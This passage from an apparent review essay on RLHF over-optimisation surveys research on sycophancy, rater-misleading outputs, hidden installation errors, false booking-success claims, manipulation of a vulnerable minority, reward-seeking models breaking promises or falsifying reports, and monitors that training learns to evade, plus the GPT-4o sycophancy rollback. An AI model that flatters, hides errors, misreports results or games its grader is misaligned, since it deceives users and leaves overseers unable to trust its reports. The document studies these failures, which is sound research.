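$$\beta\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\star)\big]$$

The square-root rule is the special case in which scores follow a normal distribution. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short of it at every distance tested. At the largest distance, best-of-$n$ needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical in a product.

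### How a taste for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A = 1$ if a reply agrees and $A = 0$ if it corrects the user. The ideal policy gives each reply the weight $w = e^{r/\beta}$, so the share of agreeing replies after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, with both averages taken over the starting model's replies. Subtracting the original share, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, gives

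$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreeing replies receive more weight on average than corrections. A developer can estimate the difference before training, using only the starting model's replies and their scores.

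When the KL penalty is high, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition is simply that agreeing replies score higher on average. Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction, the share of agreeing replies rises to 29% with $\beta = 1$ and to 65% with $\beta = 0.25$.

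With a lower penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Corrections score 0.7 points higher on average, but training can still favor agreement because of the charming replies.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
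| 4 | 17.8% |
| 1 | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% |

This assistant becomes more honest with light training but sycophantic with heavy training against the same reward model. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would wrongly expect more training to make it more honest.

The score gap between agreeing and correcting replies comes from the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices correctly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing reply. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. This happens, for example, if raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, which is 54% of the time overall.

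Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ selection made a separate model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so some of the gap may come from higher scores for an encouraging style.

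They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the reply that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to every thumbs-up from a user.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{\text{average weight of agreeing replies}}{\text{average weight of corrections}}\right\}$$

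In the example with the charming replies and $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.86 points, which brings agreement back to exactly 20%. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is closest to what training would otherwise have produced. But this correction leaves the original 20% in place, and it requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse the user in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the facts on the other side.

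### A stronger penalty or an earlier stop

Raising the KL penalty is the simplest way to limit over-optimisation, but in the 2022 experiments it made little difference to quality at any given distance from the starting model. It only stopped training earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping and caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early requires knowing when quality has peaked. The proxy score can't show this because it is still rising, so the developer needs new judgments of the current responses. If the new raters, like the original ones, are too easily swayed by confident answers, their approval may keep rising too.

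The penalty also protects much better against strange responses than against ordinary faults. If the starting model produces some kind of response with probability $p$, a policy that produces nothing else can have a KL distance as small as $\log(1/p)$. For gibberish that appears once in a million responses, this is 13.8. For the invented studies it is 4.6, about the same as best-of-256 sampling. For flattery that already appears in a fifth of replies, it is 1.6. A KL limit high enough to allow useful improvement will therefore usually allow flattery too.

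Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from errors in the score grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared errors whose extreme values are very rare (light tails) with errors whose extreme values are more common (heavy tails). With light tails, loosening the penalty can make the ideal policy as good as the developer likes, but with heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

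The penalty can greatly reduce real improvement. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting where training was already suppressing those answers, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to its original mix of right and wrong answers.

Other ways of restraining the policy may work better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced it with a penalty on the size of the training gradients, which performed better, especially when the reward model was weak. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) limits how far responses move within the reward model's compressed internal representation, which gives the policy more freedom in its wording. Restraint still leaves the errors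 in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point, calling the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", and recommends making the reward itself more robust.

### Several reward models instead of one

One way to do that is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models each give a plain answer 1 point and give a second answer 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The second answer wins on the mean, 1.2 to 1, but loses on the median, 0 to 1. It also loses, −1.2 to 1, under a pessimistic rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean.

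Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from different random starting points and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. On ordinary test data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about responses from a policy trained against one of them, so the usual accuracy test had missed real differences between them.

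Ensembles of five reward models worked better than a single one. When the largest reward models chose the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' results, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning. The method of combining the five scores made little difference.

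The ensembles failed when all five members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault. The pessimistic rule doesn't help in these cases because it only penalises disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members can disagree about close calls and still agree on a wrong answer about responses far from the training data.

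Adding more reward models wouldn't solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the result of training on its mean score approaches that of training on the average reward model's score. If that average is correct, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ reward models, but if it is biased, the policy ends up with the same bias. Suppose each score has an error shared by all the models and an independent error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error then has a standard deviation of 0.71 for one reward model and 0.55 for the mean of five, and it never falls below 0.5.

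Reward models that learn from the same raters will share those raters' systematic errors, even if their pretraining differs. With $\beta = 0.1$, even the three-point shift towards comforting answers in the illustration based on Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would make the ideal policy write the comforting answer 3.3 times as often as an otherwise equally likely alternative. Every reward model in the ensemble would also score the comforting answer higher.

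### Fresh labels during training

New judgments can correct a reward model's mistakes if raters recognise the fault. Only 2% of pairs of responses from the original assistant contain one answer that cites an invented study and one that doesn't, so raters may rarely see the problem, and the reward model gets few chances to learn about it. Once optimisation has made half the responses faulty, half of the pairs contain one of each, and raters who check citations will quickly teach the reward model to score the faulty ones lower.

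If the developer waits too long between rounds of labelling, a fault can become so common that most comparisons can't reveal it. When 92.4% of responses have the fault, both responses in 85% of pairs have it, and choosing between them doesn't show that it is a fault. The developer can avoid this by labelling more often or by including responses from an earlier version of the assistant in the comparisons.

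Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of relabelling from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model at each one, the gain becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(u - v\log d + v \log k)$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $0.69\,v\,d$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that $u$ and $v$ stay the same and that the distances can be added together, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

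Later simulations support the idea of diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach because the policy didn't carry over behaviour learned from earlier reward models, but it also limited how far the policy could improve. In practice, one release of Meta's AI characters failed even though the team kept collecting new preference data.

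In these simulations, the gold model's scores account for every fault, but human raters miss some. If raters prefer answers with impressive citations and never look them up, each new round of labels further trains the reward model to score invented studies highly. A much smaller number of labels from people who check the citations would correct this.

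## Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

An assistant whose raters overlook some faults may get better at passing inspection without getting better at its job.

An assistant may tell a user that a flight is booked when the booking failed. The user sees the same message whatever the cause. The assistant may have misread the booking system's reply. If the user clicks thumbs-up, training reinforces the mistake, which is a rewarded error. Or the reply may have clearly reported the failure, but training had made false claims of success a habit because they earned approval. This is learned deception, even if nothing in the model represents the user as someone to fool. The behaviour is closer to intentional deception if the assistant infers that the user can't see the error and claims success for that reason.

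### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

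People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The reading judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programming judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

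The team trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments on this kind of task, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. The table shows the judges' figures before and after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
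| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the result.

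Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The reading judges used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the judges in each group.

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and it kept to one line of argument. The original model also invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, a judge spotted a missing condition in the original model's clearly organised program, which passed 58.1% of the benchmark's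 tests. The trained model's program passed 32.6% of them, but it passed all three tests the judge wrote.

### Was it the reward or the time limit?

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that judges approved rose much less than before. The models had therefore become misleading because they were rewarded for looking right, not because reinforcement learning always has that effect.

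Part of the result is unsurprising given how the programming model was rewarded. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. A model trained this way will naturally pass the simple tests that judges write. The reward was still a reasonable substitute for a hurried judge. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one judge and another and 0.49 between the judges and true correctness. The reading results are better evidence about approval feedback, because both of those reward models learned from human choices.

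The time limit must have made the judges easier to mislead. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so in three minutes judges could only search for the relevant part. The correct answers had been established by people with no time limit. The study didn't vary the limit, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain if judges had an hour. The effect appeared even though the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but that reward model may have added errors of its own. Users whose clicks train a product probably give each answer less attention than paid judges with three minutes.

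The models may not have internally distinguished their wrong answers from correct ones. The researchers tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this approach had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF programs, the probe did little better than guessing. This could be a weakness of the probe, but it is also what we would expect if the model had no correct answer to hide. RLHF can make unintended mistakes more persuasive by reinforcing the ones that judges accept.

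### When raters see only part of the work

A rater with unlimited time can still miss what the assistant did out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of everything that happened, $s$, and let $o$ be the part the rater sees. The rater assigns a probability $B(s' \mid o)$ to each course of events $s'$ that could have produced it. The value that the rater perceives is then

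$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF learns this perceived value and trains the policy to maximise it.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so that a failed installation produces the same log as no attempt. Suppose a rater who sees this log considers a failure and no attempt equally likely.

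| What happens after the drivers install | True value | What the log shows | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| Agent doesn't try CUDA | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |

The perceived value of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that shows errors is worth $(11-4)/2 = 3.5$, and the rater perceives this correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth $(11-5)/2 = 3$, but the rater perceives $(11-2)/2 = 4.5$, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the trained policy looks better than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate its results by more.

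With these values, a rater has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before showing errors becomes the better strategy. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the rater is 90% sure, and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that at $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -4.4$. Trying CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see that no errors are hidden. The paper calls this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less.

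Lang and colleagues prove that one of these failures, or both, must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the one that is truly best. The proof assumes that a given course of events always produces the same log and that raters judge consistently by their beliefs, so ordinary rating mistakes would add further errors. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem.

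A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can't always correct for those beliefs, even with unlimited ratings. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the hiding command, so the developer can learn only an average of the values of the two versions, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A reward model could score the hidden version far too high and the open version far too low and still fit every rating. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, a version that used the rater's exact beliefs chose the right policy in three, but in the case in the table the agent kept hiding its errors.

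In this theory, the agent can learn to hide errors without any concept of a rater, because hiding them scores well and training reinforces it. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would judge its average performance correctly, but real raters rarely know how the agent tends to behave.

### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Chat products create this situation when an assistant uses tools that the user can't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in four simulated settings. In each round, the users talked with the current model and gave especially good or bad conversations the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team then updated the model with KTO, and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped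 rising. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Travel and other bookings | Apparent success, but not news of an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to avoid the subject |
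| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after choosing the harmful option | To leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error, which the model could read but the user couldn't. If the model mentioned the error, the user tended to respond negatively. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also sometimes carried on as if it hadn't tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. These replies are a clearer case of learned deception than the persuasive answers in Wen's study, because the model had received the error message.

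Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### Targeting a small minority

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs will reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users' background descriptions presented them as independent, and these users rewarded appropriate advice. The rest, as few as 2%, were presented as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the minority while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences in the users' descriptions also worked as cues, so the effect didn't depend on describing the minority as gullible.

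Ratings from the other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because the policy's response depends on the whole conversation. Those ratings discourage harmful replies in conversations like those users' own, but have little effect on conversations that look different. The policy gets the highest total reward by treating the two groups differently, as useful personalisation would.

Standard tests did not detect the change. On two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Those tests included no users like the ones it had learned to exploit. A random sample of real conversations would be more informative. If the model misbehaves with every vulnerable user, a sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one case, although someone still has to recognise the harm.

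Models are less able to target paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This protection disappears if annotators rate their own conversations with the model.

### Why filters and safety data didn't fix it

The researchers mixed safety examples into every round of training, using public datasets of harmless and harmful replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting only slightly. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.

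The team also had GPT-4o mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the flagged conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

Filtering with an AI judge failed in different ways in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. Filtering stopped the booking model from claiming false success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. That may be worse for the developer, who will eventually hear complaints from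 travellers left without a ticket but probably not from those who decided not to travel.

Later research has found that when an automated monitor makes systematic errors, penalising the responses it flags can similarly teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, GRAFT, which adds a removable set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags a response, training on that response can change only those parameters, which the developer later deletes. Being flagged doesn't affect a response's reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor.

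*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Deleting the extra parameters also removed cheating that the monitor had never caught, presumably because the uncaught cheating relied on much of what the model had learned from the flagged cases. The monitors were simple, and it is unclear whether the method would work for flattery or evasive advice, where even a careful judge can struggle to say which replies are bad.

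### How much can simulated users prove?

An obvious objection to the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that the researchers gave the users their weaknesses. Language models played the users and followed instructions about what to like, and the training rewarded whatever these simulated users liked. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is especially artificial, because users who made the harmful choice were made to enjoy it.

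Williams and colleagues reply that only a small fraction of real users would have to behave this way. They add that repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite Wen's study, in which models misled real people, and argue that users should be easier to exploit than outside judges because the model knows something about them.

This defence is reasonable, and the simulations are good evidence about what training does when some users reward harmful replies. But the size of the real effect is still unknown, because the simulations don't measure how many users do this. The booking result depends least on invented personalities, because almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a flight is booked, and a person who rates the conversation immediately can't know that it isn't.

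Real feedback is also much sparser. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 1,000 hearts. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as everyone else, about 20 of those hearts would come from them. A small product might never collect enough for its model to learn the pattern. A product with a billion messages would collect about 20,000 hearts from vulnerable users, and more if they react more often than others.

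The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The team tried optimising over as many as ten, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful. Manipulation that develops over weeks may therefore be harder to learn, or may need better training methods than the team had.

### Do models pursue approval itself?

Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by asking a trained therapy model to reason in private before it replied. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. It often expressed willingness to manipulate the user for the user's own good, and in rare cases stated an openly harmful motive. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Training had apparently taught this model to justify whatever had earned reward,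 so its justifications are poor evidence of its reasons.

A more direct approach is to change what a model believes about its grader (the person or program that scores its work) and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking, for example if it considers faking a test result but does the work properly because it expects to get caught. It might cheat if it expected nobody to check.

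Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on OpenAI's o3. They used versions from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating that the grader prefers one behaviour and that users or the developer prefer the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
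2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe preferences but never show an AI acting on them, so the copies can't just imitate an example.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose the behaviour.

If $R$ is the rate of a behaviour $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer doesn't}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

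A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference when the user's preference conflicts with it. The conflict is essential because, without it, a model that learned that graders like a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the late version had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, the rate was 9%. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

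The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, although the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and the developer and didn't mention a grader, the split between the two hardly changed from the early version to the late one. It is therefore unlikely that the late version had just become better at absorbing the documents.

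This experiment comes closer than the others to showing intent. In one selected example, the late version's written reasoning included a reminder that leadership wanted honesty, a prediction that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, and the statement "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The model then broke the promise. Written reasoning alone would be weak evidence, but the model's behaviour also changed when the researchers changed its belief. The experiment can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

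The result is limited evidence about human approval because it comes from one training run, on mostly short coding tasks with an automated grader. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may be reward-seeking in the kind of task it trained on but not in others, and they didn't test ordinary chat.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to write documents that reliably influenced behaviour. Even so, the result counts against the view of Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking.

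One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a toy mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 100 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader will check can earn it in all 10,000. With enough variety, the habit can become more common than the tricks even if it is rare at the start.

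Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework. It breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. The team verified the framework empirically across different models and training pipelines. It concerns how traits spread, so it can't establish that any particular assistant is reward-seeking. If the toy model is right about variety, though, assistants trained on approval are worrying, because they meet a very wide range of requests and guessing what the rater will like helps with nearly all of them.

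Whether a model tracks its raters affects how well better labels would work. Labels from people who check citations can teach an assistant to stop inventing studies, but a reward-seeking assistant might stop only when it expects a check. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Christiano's precaution is to choose which responses to check at random, and only after the model has acted, which would leave such an assistant with no cue that a check is coming.

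## What happened when companies trained assistants on user reactions?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have all trained models on users' reactions and published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts involve real people with their own weaknesses, rather than simulated users whose weaknesses a researcher chose. Each company decided what to disclose, so the accounts probably leave out some failures, but they cover training at a scale that no outside researcher can reproduce.

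### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards OpenAI already combined in training. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

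Changes that are harmless separately can add up in this way. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. Suppose also that $\beta = 0.1$ and the two replies were equally likely before training. With only one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.6 points, and the ideal policy writes it about 400 times as often as the flattering one. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore see an honest assistant every time. With all three changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and the ideal policy writes it about 7 times as often as the honest one.

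The thumbs reward is the main suspected cause, since OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

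OpenAI had some warning. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, although its standard test results looked good and users in the A/B tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Accounts differ on how specific the concerns were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well.

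The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery. They measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test.

Users complained as soon as the update was out. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The people who complained may have been a vocal minority whose views hardly affected the averages. Flattery is also easier to spot when people see many examples of it. Someone may enjoy a compliment and realise that it means nothing only when other people post theirs.

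On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On the Monday, it began rolling the model back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an even older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

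OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, released that August, was much less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures. On a test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

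Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests for flattery by then, but it still had a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. A year later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when warranted.

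### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues at Meta published a controlled comparison of the same model trained with three different weights on user reactions. They chose the heart reaction partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

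This link is weak evidence that hearts are a good training target. People who like the chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so the link doesn't show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, since only 0.1% of messages get a heart and the study's most successful model raised that rate to 0.128%. Even if the link were entirely causal, a rise of that size would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

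The reward model was much better at predicting hearts. The team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many of the individual errors, so the model could rank chatbots well while often misjudging a single response. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

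None of those ten versions had been trained on predicted hearts, so the correlation couldn't show whether the predictions would stay reliable once a model was trained to increase them. The next experiment tested this with three versions, compared in the table, that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hearts, change | – | +18% | +33% |
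| Actual hearts, change | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

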